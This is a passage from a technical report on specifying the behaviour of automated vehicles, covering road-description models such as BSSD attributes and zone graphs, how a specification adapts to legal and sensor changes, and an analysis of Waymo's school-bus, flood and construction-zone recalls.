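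Their grid is also centred on the car, so an object's zone depends on the car's position. As the car approaches the stripes, they pass from the far zone into the near one, although nothing on the road has changed. The first rule printed in the paper applies only while the stripes are in the far zone. This causes no problem in their example, because they apply the rules to a single starting scene, but a specification for the whole approach would need further rules. Salem and colleagues also expect to refine the grid repeatedly until it suits a set of scenarios, and each refinement could change the meaning of rules already checked.

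### Layers and lists of conditions

Salem and colleagues describe the road using the five-layer model, which sorts everything in a traffic scene into groups. According to *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020), it grew out of a four-layer model that covered the basic road network, situation-specific adaptations of that network, the road users, and the environmental conditions. Later researchers split the road network into two layers to separate the road's layout from the traffic rules. The six-layer model adds digital information and rearranges the first two layers, as *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes.

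| Layer | Five-layer model | Six-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout | Road network and traffic guidance objects |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure, including signs and markings | Roadside structures |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Movable objects | Dynamic objects |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Environmental conditions |
| 6 | – | Digital information |

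The stripes of a zebra crossing are therefore in layer 2 of one model and layer 1 of the other. The contents of the layers vary even between papers that cite the same model. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses the six-layer model but puts traffic control and traffic law in layer 2. This is harmless within a project that keeps to one version, but it could cause trouble if a supplier delivers a description in which "layer 2" means something else.

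Layers are useful as a checklist, because an engineer who works through them has to consider roadworks at layer 3 and fog at layer 5. But they don't specify how to drive. Lippert, Glatzki and Winner (2022) object in *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* that such models represent each element as the human eye sees it. The description includes a blue sign but not the duty it imposes, so somebody still has to work out what the combination of signs and markings requires.

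Taxonomies for the operational design domain (ODD) have the same limitation. ISO 34503, the international standard for such taxonomies, supplies the definition of "target operational domain" that Salem and colleagues adopt. Lippert and Winner explain in *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles* that an older British specification, PAS 1883, divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. With a taxonomy like this, a developer can state that a shuttle may operate on roads with zebra crossings in light rain, but still has to specify what the shuttle should do at the crossing. A taxonomy does fix the vocabulary, so two teams that use it are less likely to mean different things by "crossing".

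### Zones that call for the same behaviour

A zone graph describes the road in terms closer to behaviour. Butz and colleagues at Bosch developed it as part of *SOCA*, the method that groups cases into equivalence classes. The patent application *Method for Controlling a Vehicle* (Rausch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) explains it in more detail.

The method divides a road map into zones. Static zones, such as a pedestrian crossing or the middle of a junction, follow from the map alone. Dynamic zones also depend on the car's speed. If the speed limit drops at a sign, for example, there is a zone before the sign in which the car has to brake. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs about 31 metres. A car already driving at 30 km/h needs no braking zone, so its graph has two zones instead of three.

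The zones become the nodes of a graph, which omits details such as the radius of a bend or the angle of a junction. Many different junctions can therefore share one graph. Each zone is in one of three states:

- It is occupied if another road user is in it.
- It is threatened if another road user could enter it while the car wants to pass.
- Otherwise it is free.

The car must stop before a crossing that is either occupied or threatened, so the two cases belong to the same equivalence class.

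The "threatened" state defines "near the crossing" better than the position of a line on a grid does. Rausch and colleagues derive it from a model of how each road user can move. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to reach and clear the crossing. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s threatens the crossing from up to 5.6 metres away, and a child who runs at 3 m/s threatens it from up to 12 metres. The distance now has a reason behind it and adapts to the car's speed. However, the definition considers only what a person could do, so someone reading a message beside the crossing also counts as threatening it. Engineers still have to choose the speeds they assume for people, and they need some account of intention if the car is ever to drive past someone standing still.

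The graph grows quickly in a town. For a right turn at a four-way junction with traffic lights and two pedestrian crossings, the patent application lists five static and nine dynamic zones, and the car passes through up to five phases. Rausch and colleagues keep the graph manageable by analysing a crossing separately from its junction and storing each analysis for reuse. They argue that this greatly reduces the number of scenarios to describe, but the application contains no results from a real road network.

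Lippert and colleagues criticise zone graphs for omitting some traffic rules, such as speed limits and overtaking bans, and for already taking account of what the vehicle can do. The first criticism is only partly true of the earlier patent application, which works through a speed limit in detail. The second is true of the braking zone, which depends on the car's deceleration. This conflicts with requirement 7, under which a specification must not presuppose a technical solution. Developers will need braking distances eventually, but a specification is easier to revise if the legal limit and the car's braking ability are recorded separately.

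### The Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description

*Behavioral Attributes for a Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD)* (Glatzki, Lippert and Winner, 2021), from TU Darmstadt, proposes attaching a few behavioural attributes to each piece of road instead of a list of signs and markings, so that the description contains only what the fixed surroundings and the traffic rules together permit at each place.

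The attributes define a behaviour space, which is the set of behaviours that are legally possible for the vehicle. It contains limits and does not prescribe a manoeuvre. An atomic behaviour space is a section of the road network within which the attributes do not change, and it is usually a piece of one lane. Lippert and colleagues use four attributes:

- **Speed** is the highest permitted speed and, where there is one, the lowest. It can include conditions such as the time of day or the weather.
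- **Boundary** covers the edges of the space: one at the entry and one on each side. Crossing an edge is allowed, prohibited, physically impossible, or allowed under a condition. A stop line at traffic lights has two conditions, one for when the lights are working and one for when they are off.
- **Reservation** determines who has priority in the space. It can belong to the vehicle's own type of road user, to another type, to two types equally, or to nobody. If others have priority, the description also includes links to the places they may come from. The vehicle must not obstruct them and has to leave the space as soon as possible.
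- **Overtake** states whether overtaking is permitted, again with conditions if necessary.

The condition for traffic lights that are off covers a case that the simple rules in the previous section missed. Asking the same questions about every piece of road makes such a gap easier to see.

Glatzki later added lighting as a fifth attribute, but derived formal test criteria only for the original four.

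#### One street in five pieces

Consider a straight street, 200 metres long, with one lane in each direction. The speed limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h after 60 metres. The centre line is dashed at first and becomes solid at 100 metres, to stop people overtaking before a zebra crossing. The crossing is 4 metres wide and begins at 160 metres. After it, the centre line is dashed again. For a car in the right-hand lane, this gives five atomic behaviour spaces:

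| Piece of road | Speed limit | Entering | Crossing the centre line | Priority | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 m | 50 km/h | Allowed | Allowed | Vehicles | Yes |
| 60–100 m | 30 km/h | Allowed | Allowed | Vehicles | Yes |
| 100–160 m | 30 km/h | Allowed | Prohibited | Vehicles | Yes |
| 160–164 m | 30 km/h | Only if the car can pass through without stopping | Same condition | Pedestrians | No |
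| 164–200 m | 30 km/h | Allowed | Allowed | Vehicles | Yes |

In the third row, the restriction belongs under "boundary" because the solid line only forbids drivers to cross it. The line is there to prevent overtaking, but a car can still pass a cyclist without touching it if the lane is wide enough. A no-overtaking sign would change the last column instead. An engineer who wrote "no-overtaking line" in a scenario description would confuse two different rules.

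The second and fifth pieces have identical attributes, although one is before the crossing and the other is after it. Lippert and colleagues require that places with the same demands always have the same description. The street therefore has five pieces but only four different sets of demands.

The full description is larger than this table. Each piece also needs attributes for the opposite direction of travel, because an overtaking car drives the wrong way along the other lane. With five pieces, two lanes and two directions, the description needs 20 sets of attributes. Lippert and colleagues point out that Lanelet2, an open map format that already links traffic rules to lanes, has no information about driving in a lane against its intended direction. A change in either lane also divides both lanes into new pieces. If the 30 km/h limit for oncoming traffic ended at 70 metres instead of 60,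 there would be six pieces.

The description of the street leaves out a braking zone before the 30 km/h sign, because the zone's length depends on the car. Lippert and colleagues also exclude poor visibility, slippery surfaces, and rules that apply everywhere, such as the duty to avoid collisions.

### How well it has worked

Lippert and colleagues compared a right turn at a T-junction in a 30 km/h zone in Darmstadt with a zebra crossing in the same city, on a two-lane road with a 50 km/h limit, cycle lanes and parking. The two places look very different, but in both the car must give priority to pedestrians from either pavement, and may enter only if it can pass through without stopping. The speed limits, overtaking rules and side boundaries differ. The researchers conclude that developers could use the same test criteria for yielding to pedestrians at both places.

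They converted sections of road in Darmstadt and Karlsruhe without complications. This is reasonable evidence that four attributes are enough for ordinary German streets, though they do not claim it proves the description works everywhere.

Lippert and Winner found a limit to reusing tests when they tried to select routes that suit a vehicle's abilities. In their scheme, each piece of road on a route has a set of driving requirements, and each vehicle has sets of driving capabilities for which it has passed tests. A vehicle may enter a piece of road only if at least one of its proven sets matches the requirements there. In one example, a right turn at a stop sign, the car has to stop before it enters the turn and give priority to cars and cyclists from two directions. Joining the pieces into a route adds the requirement that the car make it clear to those road users that it is giving way.

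The attributes alone made many junctions look identical. A right turn where the other road joins at a sharp angle behind a hedge has the same reservation, and so the same legal demands, as one with a clear view, but it is much harder to drive. Lippert and Winner therefore added seven kinds of information for reservations, including the speed limit for the road users who have priority, the position and shape of the areas they come from, and anything that blocks the view of those areas. Developers could still reuse the pass criterion at junctions with the same reservation, but they would have to repeat more of the tests than the comparison in Darmstadt suggests.

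When they applied the method to a real road network, they could generally identify suitable routes, and different junctions led to different routes. They also list several challenges that remain before anyone could use the method in practice. In a dissertation on the same subject, *Capability-Based Routes for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lippert (2023) calculated routes through part of Darmstadt for several sets of capabilities.

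The most useful test for a behaviour specification is probably the one in the other Darmstadt dissertation, because it involved a real car. In Glatzki's method, software divides the road network in detailed maps into pieces, infers the attributes of each piece, and merges neighbouring pieces with the same attributes. The attributes then serve as formal criteria for when a drive has broken a rule. Glatzki applied these criteria to a prototype's test drives, in scenarios such as following a lane and moving over to pass a parked vehicle, and found faults in how the prototype interpreted and followed the rules, including violations of the boundary and reservation attributes. Tests of one prototype in a few scenarios cannot show how many faults the method would miss.

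The results for a learned planner are weaker. *Formal Falsification Criteria as a Basis for Behavior Planning* (Hülsmann, 2021), a master's thesis from the same institute, derives six criteria for rule violations from an early version of the description. They cover collisions, obstructing others, crossing the entry boundary, crossing the side boundaries, speed and overtaking. Hülsmann could turn only four of them into complete formal criteria. He then trained a simple planner by trial and error in simulation, with penalties for violations. The planner adjusted its speed promptly when the limit changed and avoided changing lanes.

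The second result is less impressive than it sounds because lane changes were prohibited or impossible at most places on the simulated road, so a planner that had only learned never to change lanes would have done equally well. For the remaining criteria, Hülsmann concluded that the planner and the size of the penalties and rewards needed more work. The thesis shows that a learning system can use the description, but not that the description is enough to teach it to drive legally.

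All of these tests come from the institute that developed the method. A trial by a manufacturer in a country with different road rules would be more convincing.

### Whether fixed surroundings are enough

Salem and colleagues object that the Darmstadt approach does not include the behaviour of other road users. This matters at a zebra crossing, where the right manoeuvre depends on whether anyone wants to cross. The description records that pedestrians have priority and which pavements they come from, but it cannot represent a particular pedestrian standing at the kerb and looking at her phone.

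But a description of fixed surroundings captures rules that many scenarios share, as Salem and colleagues also acknowledge. Suppose an engineer combines three car speeds, two car directions and four pedestrian positions at one crossing. Pedestrians have priority in all 24 resulting scenarios. The engineer can state this rule once by attaching it to the crossing, rather than writing it into each scenario, which would create 24 chances to get it wrong and require 24 edits if the law changed.

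This seems a good reason to keep the fixed part separate, though it doesn't fully answer the objection. On the street described above, a pedestrian who steps into the road a few metres before the stripes is in the third piece, where vehicles have priority. Only the general duty to avoid collisions protects her, even though German courts have sometimes allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. The crossing now has a sharp edge, so the description is no longer ambiguous about what is near it, but the edge may be in the wrong place. Developers could extend the fourth piece by a few metres on each side, and they would have to record why.

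For the part of a specification that comes from traffic law, the Darmstadt description looks like the best of these options. It is the only one with both a precise unit of road and a published test on a real vehicle. It needs a second description to cover road users and what they might do. The free, occupied and threatened states from the zone graphs would suit this well. Developers could apply these states to the atomic behaviour spaces, so that both descriptions refer to the same pieces of road.

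### Starting from a list of behaviours

Shinde and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, argue that an ODD defines where a vehicle may operate but not what it must be able to do there. Their taxonomy, published in August 2026, lists 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for towns and five for hubs, the depots where trucks queue and dock. They derive these three domains from the six layers. For instance, highways have structured lanes and the other road users are mostly vehicles, while hubs have their own site rules in addition to traffic law.

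A behaviour becomes a "competency" when engineers add the conditions and a way to measure success. For example, "change lanes" is a behaviour, and "change lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap" becomes a competency once it has measurable limits for a pass. Shinde and colleagues also note which of four properties matter most for each behaviour: safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency. The Darmstadt description covers only the legal part of compliance and leaves out courtesy, which Shinde and colleagues include.

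Each test combines a behaviour b with a setting ω for all six layers, written as b ⊗ ω. In the example, a car changes lanes on a three-lane highway at night in the rain while another vehicle cuts in at a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The formula makes scenarios easy to generate but does not determine which ones to test. If each layer had only five settings, there would be 15,625 combinations for each behaviour and 328,125 in total. Most of the pass thresholds are also symbols without numerical values. The example gives numbers only for the time allowed to centre the car in its new lane (three seconds) and the increase in the minimum time to collision for rain and darkness (an illustrative 20%).

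The taxonomy is a less reliable guide to the required behaviour than the attributes are. It lists "speed limit compliance" for highways and "speed zone compliance" for towns as separate behaviours, although both depend on one number attached to a piece of road. It classes avoiding pedestrians at a crossing as sideways control, with safety as the only main property. At a zebra crossing, however, the car mainly has to brake, and the law requires it to give way. That duty is listed separately under "yield / right-of-way", so a team working only from the crossing entry could miss it. The authors call the list illustrative and incomplete, and report using it to specify a planner that enforces rules.

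A list of behaviours is most useful for requirement 6, identifying the capabilities a vehicle needs, because it gives engineers a starting point. The attributes can then supply the legal limits for each behaviour at each place.

### Roadworks and outdated maps

Any description stored in a map can become wrong overnight. Suppose roadworks close the right-hand lane of the example street between 100 and 160 metres. Workers put up a 20 km/h sign and paint a yellow line that leads traffic into the opposite lane. In Germany, yellow markings override white ones. The speed limit there has changed, and drivers now have to cross the solid white line and share the remaining lane with oncoming traffic. Three of the four attributes are out of date, and only the one for overtaking might still be right.

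Layer 3 of the layer models covers temporary changes to the road, but a list of behaviours based on such a model can still omit them. Shinde and colleagues start from a model with a layer for temporary changes, yet none of the 21 behaviours they list is specifically about roadworks.

An outdated map can make the car too cautious or not cautious enough. At the roadworks, a car that relied on the old attributes would not cross the white line and would block the street. If the town had instead painted a new zebra crossing, the old map would still show that vehicles have priority there, and the car would not plan to yield. The second error is more dangerous and harder to notice, because the car would drive normally until somebody tried to cross.

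With Glatzki's software, updating the attributes takes little work once someone has corrected the underlying map, so the delay comes from correcting the map. The alternative is to derive the rules from what the car's sensors detect. Rausch and colleagues allow for this by accepting a current view of the surroundings in place of a stored map. Lippert and colleagues preferred a map because the car would otherwise have to interpret every combination of signs and markings while driving. A car relying on its sensors could misread a dirty sign, which is as much of a risk as using an old map.

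A car that uses both sources needs a rule for when they disagree. Following the stricter of the two works for speed, where the car would take the lower limit, and for priority, where it would yield if either source required it to. It does not work for boundaries. At the roadworks, the car may not cross the white line according to the map, but it has to cross that line to follow the yellow one, so the stricter reading would leave it stuck. For boundaries, the specification has to give temporary markings priority over the map and state how certain the car must be that it has detected one.

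## How a specification should change when needs or limits change

A specification can go out of date when a legislature amends the traffic code, engineers replace a sensor, or pedestrians turn out to behave differently than the developers assumed. The second of the nine requirements is that developers can adapt the specification when stakeholder needs or the system's limits change. In practice, they must be able to find and update everything a change affects without redoing the rest.

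### What can trigger a change

A stakeholder need can change because a new law comes into force, a company takes its service to another city, or somebody complains about a problem the developers had not considered, as San Francisco's firefighters did. Even if the old specification met the old needs, developers then have to add the new need to the ones they have collected and work out which conflicts it creates.

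Technical limits can tighten or loosen. Fog shortens the distance at which a camera can detect a pedestrian, and a better camera lengthens it. People on the street still want the same things, but the vehicle's ability to provide them changes.

Data from the road can also refute an assumption. Salem and colleagues' first zebra crossing specification treated only pedestrians in the zone next to the stripes as intending to cross. If a fleet recorded many people crossing from further back, that assumption would be wrong, even though the law and the vehicle had not changed.

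A complaint that seems to reveal a new need may have another cause, so developers should first check what the specification already requires in that situation. Suppose residents complain that the cars don't stop for people waiting at a crossing. The specification may already require a stop, and the cause may be a camera that misses people in dark clothing. Another rule about stopping would not help in that case. The check is much easier if developers can read the specification separately from the code.

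### Following one change from the law to the retest

Suppose the German legislature gave people who cycle across a zebra crossing the same priority as pedestrians. Section 26 of the traffic regulation currently protects pedestrians and wheelchair users. With a traceable specification, developers could follow the change through in five steps:

1. **Source.** They replace the old text of section 26 and look up every assumption and rule linked to it.
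2. **Assumptions.** One assumption is that only people on foot or in wheelchairs have priority. Another is how far away someone can be and still reach the crossing before the car has cleared it. For a car that needs 4 seconds, this is 5.6 metres for a walking pedestrian but 20 metres for a cyclist at 5 m/s.
3. **Rules.** The rule that infers an intention to cross mentions only pedestrians, and so does the rule that makes the car stop. Engineers extend both to cyclists.
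4. **Scenarios.** They select all scenarios with a crossing and a cyclist who could reach it in time. They can leave out motorway scenarios.
5. **Retest.** They run the selected scenarios and add new ones, such as a cyclist who approaches from behind a parked van. If the sensors cannot detect a cyclist 20 metres to the side, the car has to approach more slowly, so a change in the law has run into a technical limit.

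Without the links, an engineer would have to search the whole specification for anything that might depend on section 26. But the links cover only the dependencies that somebody has recorded. If an engineer had typed 5.6 metres into a rule without noting that it came from a walking speed, that number would probably remain in the rule after the change.

A law that removes a duty is harder to handle in the method of Salem and colleagues. Their ontologies use description logic, which is monotonic, meaning that a new statement can add conclusions but never cancel an old one. Adding a rule for cyclists therefore cannot undo the stop for pedestrians. However, if the legislature abolished priority at certain crossings, a new rule letting the car drive on there would not remove the old one. The reasoner would list both stopping and driving on, so developers would have to find and edit the old rule.

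Salem and colleagues did not test adaptability. The closest they came was the repair for the pedestrian who crossed early, which they checked in only two scenarios. A better test would be to give a team a finished specification for a whole town and a real change in the law, and count how many of the affected rules the team finds.

### How a sensor limit becomes a speed limit

A car that travels at speed v, responds after time ρ and brakes at rate a needs this distance to stop:

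d = vρ + v² / (2a)

If d is the distance at which the car detects an obstacle, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is:

v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2ad)

Censi and colleagues limited braking to 3.5 m/s² in their collision experiment. With that limit and a response time of 1 second, a car that detects obstacles at 60 metres can stop in time from a speed of up to about 62 km/h. If fog reduces the detection distance to 30 metres, the maximum speed falls to about 41 km/h. Halving the distance lowers the speed by only a third because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

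| Detection distance | 1 s response, 3.5 m/s² braking | 0.5 s response, 3.5 m/s² braking | 1 s response, 6 m/s² braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 62 km/h | 68 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 30 m | 41 km/h | 46 km/h | 50 km/h |

On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the law determines the car's top speed in clear weather, and the sensor determines it in fog. If the car stayed at 50 km/h in the fog, with a 1-second response and 3.5 m/s² braking, it would hit the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

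The table also shows that the car could keep driving at 50 km/h if it braked at 6 m/s². This would avoid the delay, but passengers would be thrown about more, and a driver close behind might not stop in time. On a slippery road, the car might not be able to brake that hard. The formula shows which combinations are physically possible, but choosing between a slower journey and harder braking requires weighing people's needs again.

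The detection distance in the formula depends on how reliable detection must be. A sensor might detect 99% of pedestrians at 30 metres and 90% at 60 metres, so somebody has to decide what detection rate is high enough. The record should include that decision too, because a new sensor may change the percentages without changing the advertised range.

### Where to record the limit

A detection distance of 30 metres describes one particular vehicle, so including it in the specification seems to break requirement 7 (no particular technical solution), but leaving it out would allow the vehicle to drive at 50 km/h in fog. Developers have at least two ways to resolve this conflict.

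Restricting the operational design domain (ODD), for example by suspending the service in fog, does not change the specification, because the target operational domain still includes fog. The difference between the two domains then shows which needs the service is failing to meet and how often, for example the number of foggy mornings that leave passengers without a ride.

Waymo did something similar after a flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which its cars might meet a flood on a faster road. When it filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles in May, it was still developing a final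 remedy.

Developers can apply a restriction like this quickly, before they understand the cause. But it works only if they can predict the condition. If fog or floodwater arrives during a trip, the car needs a rule for what to do outside its ODD.

The alternative is to keep technical limits in a separate document. The main specification could require the car to be able to stop within the distance it can observe to be clear, whatever sensors it uses. The second document would list the current vehicle's detection distance, response time and braking rate in each kind of weather. Software would calculate the safe speed from these figures and use that or the legal limit, whichever is lower. After a sensor upgrade, engineers would change a few numbers and retest the scenarios that depend on them.

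The layers cannot always be separated. On a narrow road, a car that sees only 30 metres ahead cannot safely overtake a cyclist, since an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about two seconds. The technical limit therefore rules out overtaking, and the traffic that builds up behind the cyclist creates a new conflict for stakeholders to settle. A separate layer seems best for limits that the car can handle by slowing down a little. Where driving slowly is dangerous, as it would be at 41 km/h on a motorway, restricting the ODD is safer.

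### Changing a ranked set of rules

Rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, come with a mathematical guarantee about some kinds of change. Censi and colleagues define three operations for refining a rulebook:

- **Priority refinement** adds a ranking between two rules, for example by putting clearance above lane keeping.
- **Rule aggregation** merges two rules of equal rank into one score, such as a weighted sum. The merged score must rise whenever either of the old scores rises and the other stays the same.
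- **Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each operation provably preserves every strict preference, so if the old rulebook ranks outcome x strictly above outcome y, the new one does too. The operations can change the relative ranking only of pairs that were tied or incomparable under the old rulebook.

The reason is easiest to see when a rule is added at the bottom. If x is strictly better than y, x does better on at least one existing rule. That rule outranks the new one, so x remains better than y even if it does worse on the new rule.

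Most new laws don't belong at the bottom of the rulebook. Censi and colleagues suggest writing a base rulebook for all countries and adding local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. If that rule ranked below comfort and journey time, it would only break ties, so the car would drive on the wrong side whenever that made the trip quicker. The rule has to go near the top, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

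Suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, keeping out of the way of buses second and making progress third. A car has stopped beside a school bus, and the bus seems about to pull out. Driving on clears the way, so the rulebook ranks it above waiting. A new law then requires cars to stay stopped while the bus has its red lights flashing. If developers add this rule at the bottom, the car still drives on. Adding it in second place makes the car wait, which reverses the old preference for driving on, as the legislature wanted.

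Developers do not have to recheck everything after such a change. By the definition of a rulebook, a new rule at any rank can reverse a strict preference only if the previously preferred outcome scores worse on that rule than the alternative. Developers can therefore score the outcomes the planner chose in the old scenarios on the new rule. Wherever the score is zero, the old choice is still preferred to every outcome it was preferred to before. In the example, they would need to recheck only scenarios in which the car drove past a school bus with flashing lights. This assumes that the existing rules and their scores stay the same and that the collection contains scenarios with school buses.

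Changing a number inside a rule is not one of the three operations. If developers raise the minimum clearance from 1 metre to 1.5 metres, a path that leaves 1.2 metres no longer complies, and the planner may cross the lane marking instead. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such values from data so that the car adapts to local driving culture. They argue that this cannot compromise safety as long as the safety rules stay at the top, but those rules prevent only the harms that they measure.

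### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, near students who were getting off. A media report about the incident prompted NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

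On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the system sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

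The duties to stay stopped for a school bus and to keep out of a bus's way are both sensible, and they conflict only when both apply at once. The software had included the second duty before August without causing this behaviour. Waymo described no change to either duty, only to the predictions that determined when the second applied. The rulebook theorem would not have helped, because it covers changes to rules, not to their inputs. With a traceable specification, engineers could have found every rule that depends on predicted intentions and retested the scenarios in which those rules apply alongside others.

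The remedy gives staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. If the two duties were previously unranked, this is a priority refinement, which does not reverse any earlier strict preference. If they had the opposite ranking, the remedy could affect other cases. For example, developers would need to check what the car now does if it has stopped for a school bus and a fire engine comes up behind it.

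Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. It said it believed the update had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It stated in the recall report that no collisions had occurred.

The incidents continued, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car's system prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

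The November update would not necessarily prevent this. A rule to stay stopped for a school bus works only if the system registers the bus, and here a person gave it the wrong information. Developers could require the car to stay stopped when the agent's answer conflicts with its sensor data, though it would then sometimes wait unnecessarily. Engineers who trace a rule back to the facts it relies on should also trace each fact to its source, which may be remote staff.

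In November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

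Neither side's point shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a car can pass a stopped bus without receiving a citation, and schools close for much of the summer. Judging the fix would require the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. Still, the incidents after November 2025 show that the update did not fully prevent cars from passing stopped buses.

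### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo filed another recall in June 2026, covering 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two groups of incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

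Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when the system detects it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned construction and gave remote staff more ways to help. Combining these changes was probably wise when the cause was uncertain.

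*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents, all in closed freeway lanes, between 1 October and 6 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

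California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. The company recalled 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and said that none of these incidents had caused a collision or injury. Restricting the ODD was again the measure Waymo could take at once, but this time it did so only after a regulator had acted.

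### What is known about the causes

Each of these failures could have come from the specification, perception, remote assistance or an implementation that departed from the specification. Outsiders can rarely tell which from the public record.

| Case | Known so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | After a change in prediction, the software put clearing the way above staying stopped | Whether the specification had the wrong priority, had none, or was right and the software departed from it |
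| Austin, January 2026 | A remote agent gave a wrong answer just before the car drove on | The probable cause, which the NTSB had not determined in its preliminary account |
| Other school-bus incidents after the fix | They occurred after the update | Their causes, which the regulator is investigating |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The car detected the water but did not stop | Whether the fault was in the specification or the implementation |
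| Phoenix construction zones, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise the closure signs | Why they did not, and whether better advance information would have kept them out |
| Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone | Which of the two it was in each case |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | The cars failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Why the earlier remedy was not enough |

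The flood is the clearest case in which detection was not the main problem. The system allowed the car to continue at reduced speed through water that might be too deep. This was a specification insufficiency if the developers had specified that behaviour, or an implementation fault if they had specified a stop. The recall report does not show which it was, and the same is true of the first school-bus failure.

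Waymo's other recall of 19 November raises a similar question. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then collided with something after the officer was briefly hidden from view. The system may have lost track of the officer, or nobody may have specified how long a hand signal remains valid once the officer is out of sight. More tracking data would help only with the first problem. With a traceable specification, a regulator could find out which problem occurred by asking to see the relevant rule.

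### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, requires developers to set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field after release. If monitoring reveals an unknown hazard or an assumption that no longer holds, they must reassess the risk and act if the risk is unreasonable. Each important assumption in a behaviour specification should therefore come with a plan for noticing when it fails.

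Some failures are too rare to find before release. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the first school-bus defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The regulator estimated in October that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet that drove 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of receiving at least one.

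Waymo's monitoring partly worked. It picked up the first known event, which led to no citation, and engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The update was complete eight weeks after that first event. However, the recall report's chronology lists no restriction on where or when the cars drove in the meantime, in contrast to the same-day response to the flood. Avoiding streets with school buses at the start and end of the school day would have inconvenienced some passengers but might have prevented several of the violations.

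Monitoring that relies on the vehicle's own records can miss errors in those records. In the Austin case, the agent's answer indicated that no school bus with active signals was present. Software that relied on that answer when checking the records for violations would have found none. However, the bus had exterior cameras, including some on its stop arms, and the school district reported the incident. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the fleet, such as reports from schools, the police and road workers.

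With a large fleet, developers can also tell fairly quickly whether a change has worked. If citations had continued at their autumn 2025 rate, there would have been only about a 3% chance of two weeks without one while schools were open. To settle what counts as a failed fix before the next incident, developers could write such a criterion into the specification when they make a change, along with the restriction they will impose if the vehicle fails to meet it.
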